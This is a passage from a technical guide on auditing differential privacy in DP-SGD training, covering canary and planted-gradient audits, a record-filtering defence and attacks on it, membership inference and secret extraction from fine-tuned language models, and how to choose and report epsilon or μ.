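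3. Let the attacker plant a gradient of full clipping length, still seeing only the final model.
4. Reveal every checkpoint, and compare each noisy update with the planted gradient.
5. Go back to a real input and the final model, and start training from weights that already fit the other records.
6. Leave the models alone and recompute the bound with a numerical accountant. If a theorem covers the final model of this particular training run, apply that too.

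If measured privacy loss rises with more runs or better canaries, the original audit missed something, because these changes don't give the attacker new powers. If it rises when the attacker gains a new power, such as seeing gradients or checkpoints or choosing the model's initial parameters, then the attacker's access matters. That rise doesn't by itself show that the original attack was poor.

The estimated epsilon can also fall when the attacker is given more power. Steinke and colleagues found that planted gradients gave a lower estimate than mislabelled images when the attacker saw only the final model. An attacker who can plant any gradient can also plant the gradient of any image, so the true epsilon cannot have fallen. The auditor should keep the higher of the two estimates.

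The model's starting point needs a separate test because its effect depends on the attack. A planted gradient already stands out when the attacker sees every update, so choosing the starting point would add little there. But the choice made a sevenfold difference in the CIFAR-10 audits of Annamalai and De Cristofaro, where the attacker used a real input and saw only the final model.

The auditor should also record the length of the canary's clipped gradient at every step. Short gradients limit the privacy loss that any attack on that canary can measure. Unlike failed attacks, the recorded lengths can therefore establish an upper bound on that loss, though only for that canary.

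### Two controls

The first control is an audit of a plain Gaussian mechanism with a known epsilon, which needs no training. The auditor draws one set of scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and another from one with mean μ, then runs both through the code that will process the real scores. For an epsilon of 8 at δ = 0.00001, μ is 1.67. With 200 scores on each side and a threshold fixed halfway between the means, the certified epsilon is typically about 5.8. With 1,000 scores on each side and K-fold selection, it is about 6.6. Even with a perfect attack, a real audit with the same number of models and the same rule cannot be expected to do better.

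Repeating the control many times also reveals an invalid rule, because a valid 95% bound exceeds the known value in at most 5% of repeats. The control must use the same μ as the real audit and about the same number of runs. In simulations by Dorseuil and colleagues with μ = 4, the common rule of reporting the best threshold passed this check with 100 scores per side but failed with 10,000.

The second control is to repeat the audit on a training run with too little noise for the claimed epsilon. If the estimated epsilon is still below the claimed one, passing the audit is no evidence that the real code is correct. One of the three auditing methods compared in *Let's Ask Gauss* failed this check.

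This control also shows whether the attack responds to noise. The standard backdoor that Jagielski and colleagues tested did not, since its estimate stayed close to zero even when they removed the noise.

| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| More runs, valid threshold | Estimate rises | Sampling error hid part of the leakage |
| | Estimate falls | The old figure owed something to selection bias |
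| Better canary | Estimate rises | The original attack was weak, by at least the size of the rise |
| | No change | Weak evidence of a ceiling, unless the recorded gradients are short |
| Planted gradient, final model | Estimate rises | The real inputs tried so far are less exposed than the worst case |
| | No change | Real inputs may already be close to the worst case, or both attacks are weak |
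| All checkpoints | Estimate reaches the level of the Gaussian control | The bound is close to the full-state epsilon |
| | Estimate stays well below it | Something is probably wrong with the audit, since theory predicts a near match |
| Chosen start | Estimate rises | No proof that covers every starting point can give a bound below the new estimate |
| | No change | The starting point was not what hid the canary |
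| Tighter accountant | Bound falls | The difference was accounting slack |
| | No change | The rest of the gap comes from the threat model, the data, the attack or the number of runs |
| Too little noise | Estimate exceeds the claim | The audit can detect an error of this size |
| | Estimate stays below the claim | Passing the audit is no evidence of correct code |
| Any test on the real code | Estimate exceeds the bound | The code, the accountant's assumptions or the neighbouring convention is wrong, or the audit erred by chance |

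Neither a weak attack nor conservative accounting can explain an estimate of privacy loss above the bound. Wang and colleagues got such estimates from code whose division by batch size broke the accountant's assumptions.

### A defence that drops outlying records

Modi and colleagues designed a defence that lowers the measured epsilon but leaves the accounting bound unchanged, which makes it a good test of what a low measurement means. Their filter scores each record during DP-SGD training. The main score is the largest single entry in the record's gradient. After every pass over the data, the filter drops the five highest-scoring records in each class by setting their gradients to zero for the rest of training. Over 100 passes, it removes 5,000 records, which is 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 8.3% of the MNIST training images.

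Planted records tend to have unusual gradients, so the filter often removes them before the model has learned them. It treats rare but genuine records the same way. In a version of MNIST where 0.5% of each class had an unusual colour, the filter removed all of those images. When the share was 5%, it removed 21% to 28% of them.

The DP-SGD bound stays the same if the trainer replaces the datasets between steps, as long as the replacements are still neighbours. The composition proof takes the models released so far as given and bounds how much privacy loss the next step adds for any two neighbouring datasets.

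Second, dropping the top-scoring records keeps the two datasets neighbours. A score depends only on the record and the current model, so a record in both datasets has the same score in each. Suppose one dataset has records with scores 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the other has the same records plus a canary with score 9. Dropping the top record from each leaves 4, 3 and 2 in the first dataset and 5, 4, 3 and 2 in the second. The canary is gone, but the datasets still differ by one record, the one with score 5. If the canary's score were 1, both datasets would lose the record with score 5 and still differ by the canary. A score that compared each record with the average gradient would not have this property, because adding a canary could change every record's score.

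The proof applies to any accountant based on composition, as long as the algorithm does not depend on the order of the records. It shows that the filter cannot make the bound worse, but gives no reason to think the true epsilon is lower.

### Measured values near zero

Modi and colleagues tested the filter in 25 settings, using accounting bounds of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on each of MNIST, Purchase-100 and three versions of CIFAR-10 training. The canary was a random vector on Purchase-100 and a blank image elsewhere. When they used half of the models to choose the threshold, the measured privacy loss with the filter was zero in 23 settings. Both exceptions were on Purchase-100, with 0.20 at a bound of 8 and 1.28 at a bound of 10. The filter lowered test accuracy from 87.7% to 83.1% on Purchase-100 at a bound of 10, and by at most 1.5 percentage points in the other settings.

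Under the same rule, however, the estimate for plain DP-SGD was also zero in 15 of the 25 settings. Those audits could not have detected an improvement, because they found no leakage even without the filter. The results for the ClipBKD canary at a bound of 10 are better evidence, because the filter lowered the headline estimate from 2.93 to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 3.46 to zero on MNIST.

The filter worked less well when the researchers planted 500 mislabelled images together. It removed about 75% of them, and the estimate for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. When they held out half of the models to choose the threshold, the estimate rose from 1.18 to 1.43.

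Modi and colleagues then tried to defeat their own filter with an optimised canary. They adjusted a mislabelled MNIST image over 50 rounds, training three models in each round to see when the filter dropped it. The best setting delayed removal, on average, from about the 6th of 100 passes over the data to about the 17th. With the filter on, the measured privacy loss was 0.65 for the original image and zero for the optimised one.

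This is weak evidence that no such canary exists. The search started from a single image and targeted the loss under the initial weights rather than leakage from the trained model. A better search might find a canary that stays below the cutoff and still leaves a trace in the final model.

HAMP, an earlier defence with no formal guarantee, is a reason for caution. It hides how confident a model is in its predictions, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) then designed an attack that uses only the predicted labels. When Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack, it found 28.5% of the planted members against HAMP, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It found only 0.95% against their own filter, in training without noise, but nobody had designed the attack with the filter in mind.

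### An attack that uses the filter

An attacker who can plant gradients did much better. Modi and colleagues planted 500 gradients with a single entry of 1 and 600 with an entry of −5/6 in the same position, so the two groups sum to zero. The filter ranks records by their largest entry and removes exactly 500 from one class over 100 passes. It therefore removes the 500 larger gradients and leaves the 600 smaller ones with nothing to cancel them.

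The estimate for the whole group was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it. Modi and colleagues expected a value near zero without the filter, but the planted groups probably didn't cancel completely because random sampling rarely draws them in exact proportion. The attack depends on knowing the filter's settings. With groups of 10 and 5 gradients, the filter removed both and the estimate was zero.

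With 200 models on each side, the Gaussian conversion can give an estimate of at most about 27.26, so reaching that figure means only that the attack separated the two kinds of model perfectly. A different attack, which hid 500 identical gradients just under the filter's cutoff, also gave 27.26 with and without the filter. Under the direct formula, the cancelling attack raised the estimate from 1.76 to 4.19.

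These numbers can't be compared with a bound of 10 for a single record, because they measure how easily an attacker can detect 1,100 planted gradients at once. If one record has a limit of μ, k records together have a limit of kμ. An epsilon of 10 corresponds to a μ of 2, so a group of 1,100 records could reach a μ of 2,200 without violating the guarantee. An epsilon of 27.26 corresponds to a μ of about 4.3. Divided among 1,100 records, that is about 0.004 each, so the perfect attack on the group establishes a lower bound of only about 0.01 on one record's epsilon.

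Dividing the group's epsilon by the number of records is not valid either, except when δ is zero, as in the correction that Jagielski and colleagues used. A group guarantee also has a larger δ than a single-record guarantee, and for 1,100 records it is too large to be meaningful. The two group figures can be compared with each other because they concern the same planted gradients, and they show that the filter can expose a group that would otherwise have stayed partly hidden.

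### A low measurement with a high true epsilon

The filter's guarantee covers an attacker who sees every step and can plant any gradient, but the filter gives almost no protection against that attacker. The attacker can spread a gradient of full clipping length C evenly over all d parameters, which makes each entry C/√d, or a thousandth of C with a million parameters. No gradient of length C can have a smaller largest entry, so this canary ranks near the bottom of its class and the filter keeps it to the end of training.

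The strength of the evidence at each step depends on the total length of the canary's gradient, not its largest entry, so the canary keeps the same μ as in plain DP-SGD. The true epsilon for this attacker therefore stays close to the accounting bound. An auditor who used blank images would still have measured an epsilon of zero in most settings.

The question remains open for an attacker who plants one real image and sees only the final model. Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered algorithm has a smaller true epsilon or auditors need new tests. Their filter removes the kinds of canary that auditors know how to build, so a measured epsilon near zero reflects how well the filter recognises those canaries. An attack designed for plain DP-SGD can lose its power when the algorithm changes.

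### A bound of 8 and a measurement of 1.5

Suppose a company trains an image classifier from random weights and publishes the final model but not the checkpoints. A numerical accountant gives an epsilon of 8 at δ = 0.00001. An auditor trains 200 models with a mislabelled image and 200 without it, then uses the same scores to choose the best threshold and to estimate epsilon, which comes out at 1.5. Published audits often report similar figures.

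The auditor works through the procedure and gets these invented but plausible results:

| Change | Valid lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1,000 models on each side, K-fold selection | 1.3 |
| ClipBKD instead of the mislabelled image | 2.9 |
| Planted gradient, final model only | 4.1 |
| Planted gradient, all checkpoints | 6.4 |
| ClipBKD, final model, chosen starting weights | 4.6 |

The Gaussian control has a known epsilon of 8 and a measured epsilon of about 6.6. The planted gradient with all checkpoints comes within 0.2 of that measured value, so the accounting is close to exact for an attacker who sees everything. The company cannot expect a better accountant to lower the full-state bound by much.

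The auditor then repeats the audits with half the noise. This at least doubles μ, from 1.67 to 3.3 or more, so the true full-state epsilon is at least 19. The ClipBKD audit of the final model gives 6.5, below the claimed 8, so it would not have detected the missing noise. The audit with planted gradients and checkpoints gives about 16 and would have detected it, so only that audit is useful evidence about the code.

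The original figure of 1.5 was too low for the company's own threat model, since the same attacker demonstrates at least 2.9 with ClipBKD. A weak attack therefore explains part of the gap. The true epsilon for this attacker lies between 2.9 and 8, and the table gives no tighter upper bound. The rise from 2.9 to 4.1 with planted gradients and to 6.4 with checkpoints could mean that the company's secrecy protects the record, or that nobody has found the best attack on the final model.

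The recorded gradients give an estimate of the largest epsilon that any attack on the canary could measure. Suppose the ClipBKD canary's gradient has full length for the first third of training and is close to zero afterwards. Its μ is then about 1.67 × √(1/3), or 0.96, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.2. Even an attacker with every checkpoint could measure no more than roughly that from this canary, so at least 3.8 of the gap below 8 is due to the bound's assumption of a worst-case record. A different image might keep a long gradient for longer, which would raise this limit.

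The estimate of 4.6 comes from starting weights that the company did not use, so it is not a lower bound for the company's run from random weights. However, a theorem covering every starting point could not prove an upper bound below 4.6. To lower the upper bound for its own release, the company would need a proof that uses its random, secret starting weights or some other property of its training. Until then, it can report a guarantee of 8 and a demonstrated loss of at least 2.9, and it should withdraw the 1.5.

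## Whether a low measured value justifies a larger epsilon

The noise in DP-SGD costs accuracy, so a trainer who measures 1.5 against an accounting bound of 8 has reason to ask whether all of that noise is necessary. The argument for reducing it has four premises:

1. Attacks on a model trained at the current epsilon find little leakage.
2. The real risk to the people in the training data is therefore low.
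3. The risk would stay low if the trainer added less noise.
4. Less noise would make the model more accurate.

If all four hold, the trainer should accept a larger accounting bound.

### What a larger epsilon buys

A larger epsilon improves accuracy, but by how much depends on the task and on whether the model starts from public data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at δ = 0.00001. The first three rows come from Modi and colleagues, and the last two are results by De and colleagues (2022) that Gomez and colleagues reproduce.

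| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | | 52.5 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | | 32.8 | 59.3 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | | 97.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Larger residual network, CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 | |
| CIFAR-10 after pretraining on public images | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | |

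The first network gains 17.6 percentage points when epsilon rises from 2 to 8, and more than half of that gain comes by an epsilon of 4. Going from 8 to 10 adds only 1.2 points. With a model pretrained on public images, raising epsilon from 2 to 8 adds 1.3 points, so there is much less reason to choose a larger epsilon.

The same increase in epsilon from 2 to 8 raises μ from 0.5 to 1.67. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of members that an ideal attacker could identify rises from 3.4% to 25%.

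### The case for accepting it

Industrial deployments already often use large epsilons, of 7 or more, according to Lowy and colleagues. They also report that state-of-the-art membership inference attacks have failed in experiments at epsilons of 8 or above, which they attribute to practical attackers' uncertainty about the rest of the data. The algorithm that protects the published results of the US Decennial Census has a μ of 2.7, according to Gomez and colleagues. That corresponds to an epsilon of about 14.6 at δ = 0.00001, and it would let an ideal attacker identify about 65% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

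In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (2026), an interview published by SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro said that epsilons as high as 100 often protect well against practical attacks.

A public contest tested an even larger value. In 2025, NIST invited teams to attack models that predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. Four clients had each trained a model on their own plants. The attacker played a dishonest central server that could query the models and had one client as an accomplice, and had to assign 73 plants to the right client or to none. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that did best on the two less protected sets of models. The attack trains seven different classifiers to guess membership,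 then another to combine their guesses with the model's loss. Blind guessing would get about 26% of the plants right.

| Training | Plants assigned correctly | Members found by the combined attack | Members found by a loss-based attack | Model accuracy in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 53.4% | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 80% to 85% |
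| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16% to 47% |

The two columns on members found cover one client's model, at a false positive rate of at most 1%. The last column comes from a separate simulation of the four clients training a shared model.

An epsilon of 200 is attractive to a trainer because it gives a working model and makes the attacks much less effective, whereas a model trained at an epsilon of 10 sometimes does worse than chance. If the loss-based attack had been the only one available, an audit would have found no leakage at either value.

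In the same model, the combined attack found four members and the loss-based attack found none. The combined attack's rates convert to an epsilon of about 3.5, and the certified lower bound, which accounts for the tiny sample, is about 0.5. Both figures look reassuring next to 200, but the attack still identified nearly a third of the members with at most one false accusation. Finding no members at an epsilon of 10 is also weak evidence of privacy, because finding none of 13 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 25%.

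The broadest argument for less noise is that membership inference poses little threat. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, set five conditions for a genuine threat: membership must reveal something sensitive, the model must be accurate enough to deploy and not badly overfitted, and the attack must be reliable and affordable. They checked 13 published attacks across 61 attack-dataset combinations, and no attack met all five conditions. They conclude that the accuracy lost to differential privacy looks disproportionate.

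Jebreel and colleagues' reliability test rightly accounts for the share of candidates that are members. One attack they reviewed finds 7.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, 98.7% of its accusations are correct. If only a tenth are members, which is more realistic, the figure drops to 89%, below the 95% the test requires.

The test based on an attack's compute requirements is less convincing, because any attack that trains two or more extra models counts as compute-intensive. The strongest attack of 2022 needed 32 to 256 such models, but a later one reached perfect measured precision with one to four. An attack's current compute requirements are a poor reason to release a model, because the model will still be available when attacks need less compute.

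The argument also applies to models trained without noise, so if it is sound, it supports dropping DP-SGD rather than raising epsilon from 2 to 8.

### Attacks that arrive after the release

Low measured privacy loss implies low risk only if the attacks used are nearly as good as any that will ever exist. If a better attack appears later, a company cannot recall model weights that others have downloaded, as it could patch software.

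HAMP, a defence that hides a model's confidence, shows how an evaluation can mislead. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr broke it in 2024 with an attack that collects the model's predicted labels for 18 flipped and shifted copies of an image and records which ones match the image's training label. A model that memorised the image tends to predict that label for more of the copies. In the test by Modi and colleagues, the attack used this pattern to find 28.5% of the planted members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

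A formal guarantee limits every attack, including ones no one has tried. At an epsilon of 8 (μ = 1.67), no attack can find more than 7.7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, whatever information it uses. Modi and colleagues call their own empirical measure a "moving target" and warn that it does not guarantee security against all attacks.

A trainer who uses audits to set the noise can also halve it each time an audit detects no leakage, until the available attack starts to succeed. The final noise level then depends on the sensitivity of that attack, and any noticeably better attack will find leakage that the audits missed.

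### Leakage does not stay put when the noise falls

An audit describes only the run that the auditor tested, and measured leakage can rise much faster than the bound. In Annamalai and De Cristofaro's MNIST audits with ordinary initialization, raising the accounting bound from 2 to 10 raised the measured epsilon from 0.06 to 3.41. Part of that increase arises because small losses are hard to detect with 200 models, but a trainer who saw only the 0.06 would have had no warning of the increase.

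Models trained with the same epsilon can leak very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise so that every combination had the same epsilon. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in quality, so that none looked private merely because it had learned nothing. One set of experiments used Llama 2 and invented author profiles. It treated each author's genre as the secret and measured leakage as the share of authors whose genre the model gave when asked.

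At an epsilon of 8, some of the 7-billion-parameter models gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others got few right. Training settings affected the results much more than random variation between repeated runs did. The spread widened with epsilon, model size and dataset size.

These results do not contradict the guarantee, which is an upper bound that holds for every combination of settings. Epsilon leaves out much of what determines how close a run comes to that bound. For example, the accountant's calculation does not use the learning rate. Hu and colleagues found that memorisation tended to rise with batch size, number of steps and learning rate. Trainers usually tune these settings for accuracy, and the tuning often made memorisation worse.

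A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model trained at a smaller epsilon leaks less. Suppose an agency tests a model trained at an epsilon of 8, finds the leakage acceptable and approves every model with an epsilon of 8 or less. A company could then train at an epsilon of 4 with different settings and release a model that leaks more than the one the agency tested. Hu and colleagues conclude that a threshold based on tests would have to cover a wide range of settings, including the worst.

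Tuning on private data causes its own privacy loss. Hu and colleagues follow common practice and do not count the loss from trying many settings. Privacy loss also goes uncounted when a trainer audits a model trained on private data and uses the result to choose the noise for the next one, because that choice depends on the data and the accounting bound for the final run does not cover this dependence.

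### Secrets that appear in several records

Epsilon limits what a model reveals about one record, but the same phone number may appear in fifty emails. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, in the training data of four models with roughly one to two billion parameters. The attacker then gave the model the text that preceded a planted address or number and checked whether the reply contained it.

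Without privacy protection, a Llama model revealed 16% of the secrets that had appeared 5 times, 64% of those that had appeared 10 times and 95% of those that had appeared 20 times. To check that this was not due to differences between the groups of secrets, Noor and colleagues also trained one model on the same 50 secrets at every frequency. Extraction rose from none after one appearance to 98% after 50 appearances.

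Clipping the gradients without adding noise only delayed the leak in some models. With clipping alone, the Llama model revealed almost nothing at 10 appearances and everything at 50. In another model, clipping raised the extraction rate at 50 appearances from 62% to 83%.

With full DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5, the attacks recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, and ten random replies for each secret also recovered none. Tests at epsilons of 3 and 8 recovered nothing either, and membership inference stayed close to chance at all three values. Taken alone, this is one of the best results in favour of a larger epsilon, because raising it from 3 to 8 had almost no visible effect.

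The formal guarantee for a repeated secret is much weaker than these results suggest, because the limit on μ is multiplied by the number of records that contain the secret. An epsilon of 5 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 1.12. The limit rises to 2.24, or an epsilon of about 11.5, for a secret that appears twice, and to 56 for one that appears 50 times, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee. The accounting therefore does not explain the zeros, which come from the weakness of the two attacks or from some property of these training runs.

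One such property may be that the private models learned little of anything. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% at an epsilon of 5. VaultGemma, a Google model pretrained with differential privacy, fell from 64% to 32%, about the level of guessing. Less noise would let such a model learn more, but these experiments don't show how much of the extra learning would be about individual secrets. The main experiment also used only one learning rate and one number of passes over the data, and settings like these greatly changed the results of Hu and colleagues.

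A guarantee can also be narrow, as with VaultGemma, whose formal protection covers only short sequences of text in its pretraining data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without noise, it revealed 46% of the secrets that had appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

### Whether a large epsilon means anything

Some critics think the debate over an epsilon of 2 or 8 is misplaced. In *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) note that the inventors of differential privacy consider values up to 1 safe and that some applications have used more than 50. At such values, they argue, the guarantee is meaningless and any protection is a side effect of the noise. Someone must check that protection afterwards with experiments, which removes the main attraction of a formal guarantee.

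A panel of 13 privacy specialists, including Domingo-Ferrer, reached a similar conclusion about synthetic data, meaning records that a model generates to stand in for real ones. After three rounds of anonymous scoring, the panel agreed that epsilon is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*). The panel recommended testing differentially private synthetic data with the same measures as any other synthetic data.

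They are right that a guarantee with an epsilon of 50 is empty. For a Gaussian curve, it corresponds to a μ of about 6.7, at which an ideal attacker could hold both error rates at 0.04%. But "empty" is too strong for DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8, because its actual curve rules out the near-perfect attacks that the pair (8, 0.00001) alone would permit. Kulynych and Raisaro gave a similar example for a Gaussian release, where the standard conversion from epsilon gives a risk of 99% but the full curve caps it at 26% for any attacker.

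Auditing a model after training is worthwhile, but it cannot replace the privacy guarantee. An audit that finds too much leakage is a sound reason to add noise, but a clean audit shows only that current attacks did not find too much.

### Three grounds for a larger budget

People often run together three different reasons for accepting a larger epsilon, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

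A better accountant is the safest way to lower the reported epsilon, because it leaves the noise unchanged. De and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and reported an epsilon of 8. Gomez and colleagues calculate a μ of 1.57 for that run, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.4, so the published figure was slightly loose. The trainer can report 7.4 for the same model, or cut the noise multiplier to about 8.8, which brings epsilon back to 8 but produces a model that could leak more.

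Enforced limits on an attacker's access give weaker support for a larger epsilon. New attacks cannot restore access that a company really withholds, but no theorem yet proves a smaller epsilon for an ordinary neural network from that secrecy. A trainer who relies instead on the linear-loss estimate of Steinke and colleagues should report it beside the accounting bound and state that it assumes a linear loss.

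An audit result is the weakest of the three grounds for a larger epsilon, because it doesn't guarantee anything about other attacks, datasets or training settings. It can support the other two. An audit that reaches the bound confirms that the code adds the noise assumed in the privacy accounting, and a long series of failed attacks on final models makes the linear-loss estimate more believable.

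### Choosing noise from a tolerated attack

A trainer who finds an epsilon of 2 too restrictive has a formal alternative to trusting an audit. Kulynych and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the trainer choose a tolerable level of attack success and calculate the noise needed to enforce it. The resulting limit holds against every attack, including future ones, and often requires much less noise than first converting the tolerable level into an epsilon.

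For a Gaussian curve, the calculation takes one line. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derive formulas for several measures of risk, and the one for a highest tolerable TPR at a given FPR amounts to

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

Suppose a clinic trains an image classifier on 50,000 scans with the sampling rate and number of steps that De and colleagues used, q = 0.328 and T = 2,000. The clinic wants an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members to correctly identify at most 10% of members. Then μ = −1.282 + 2.326, or about 1.04.

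The central limit formula for an attacker who sees every step, solved for σ, turns this into a noise multiplier:

σ = 1 / √(ln(1 + μ²/(q²T)))

With these numbers, μ²/(q²T) is 0.0051 and σ is about 14. The formula is an approximation and can slightly understate μ. For a σ of 9.4, it gives a μ of 1.56, while the numerical calculation gives 1.57. The clinic should therefore start with a σ a little above 14 and confirm the result with a numerical accountant.

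If the clinic had worked from a single (ε, δ) pair, it would have needed e^ε × 0.01 + δ to be at most 0.10, which requires an epsilon of 2.3 and a noise multiplier of about 26 instead of 14. A noise multiplier of 14 gives an epsilon of 4.6 at δ = 0.00001, and someone who knew only that pair would have to allow for a TPR of 99%. Both noise levels keep the attacker's TPR below 10%, so moving from an epsilon of 2.3 to 4.6 is justified here without an audit. The move could raise accuracy by several points, since De and colleagues' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65.9% at an epsilon of 2 to 73.5% at 4.

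The same μ also implies that an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 2% of members. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker's claim that someone is a member is right at most 91% of the time if half the candidates are members, and at most 53% if a tenth are. Gomez and colleagues add that the limit on the TPR applies to attacks that reconstruct a record or infer a hidden attribute, if the false positive rate is replaced by the attacker's chance of success without the model. Someone with a 1% chance of guessing a patient's record could use the model to raise it to at most 10%.

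The clinic must still decide how much privacy loss it will tolerate, since no formula can determine that. Older guidance usually gives a value of epsilon with delta at zero. To convert it to μ, Kulynych and Honkela recommend dividing epsilon by 5, or by 3 where rare events do not matter. A recommended epsilon of 1 then becomes a μ of 0.2, for which the clinic would need a noise multiplier of about 73. Most people who now train at an epsilon of 8 would find that much noise unusable, because common practice has moved far from the values its guarantees were meant for.

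The clinic should deal with repeated records before it changes the noise. If some patients have three scans in the data, their combined μ is up to 3.1, and an ideal attacker could find 79% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. To reduce this risk, the clinic can triple the noise to about 42 or keep only one scan per patient. Keeping one scan will usually reduce accuracy less.

### Reporting the result

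Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing μ instead of a single epsilon. The trainer computes the run's whole trade-off curve with a numerical accountant, then reports the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies nowhere above it, so that μ does not understate the privacy loss. The trainer can also compute the regret, which measures how far apart the two curves are. If the regret is below 0.01, μ overstates an attacker's best possible advantage by at most 2 percentage points. Gomez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that any run with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps meets this threshold. For the run by De and colleagues, the regret was 0.1%, compared with 21.7% for the (ε, δ) pair.

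A single μ also makes models with different δ comparable. A model with an epsilon of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has a μ of 1.26, so it is more private than a model with an epsilon of 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which has a μ of 1.31.

Reporting μ does not suit every algorithm. An algorithm that publishes its whole dataset with some small probability has no finite μ, and μ gives no meaningful guarantee for an algorithm with only one known (ε, δ) pair. In those cases, Gomez and colleagues advise publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as the full curve, alongside the usual epsilon.

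The clinic's report could then state a μ of 1.04 for adding or removing one scan, assuming one scan per patient, randomly sampled batches and an attacker who sees every step. If the clinic also ran an audit, the report should also give the attack, the canary, the number of models and the certified lower bound. The noise should stay at the level the clinic set based on the attack it was willing to tolerate.
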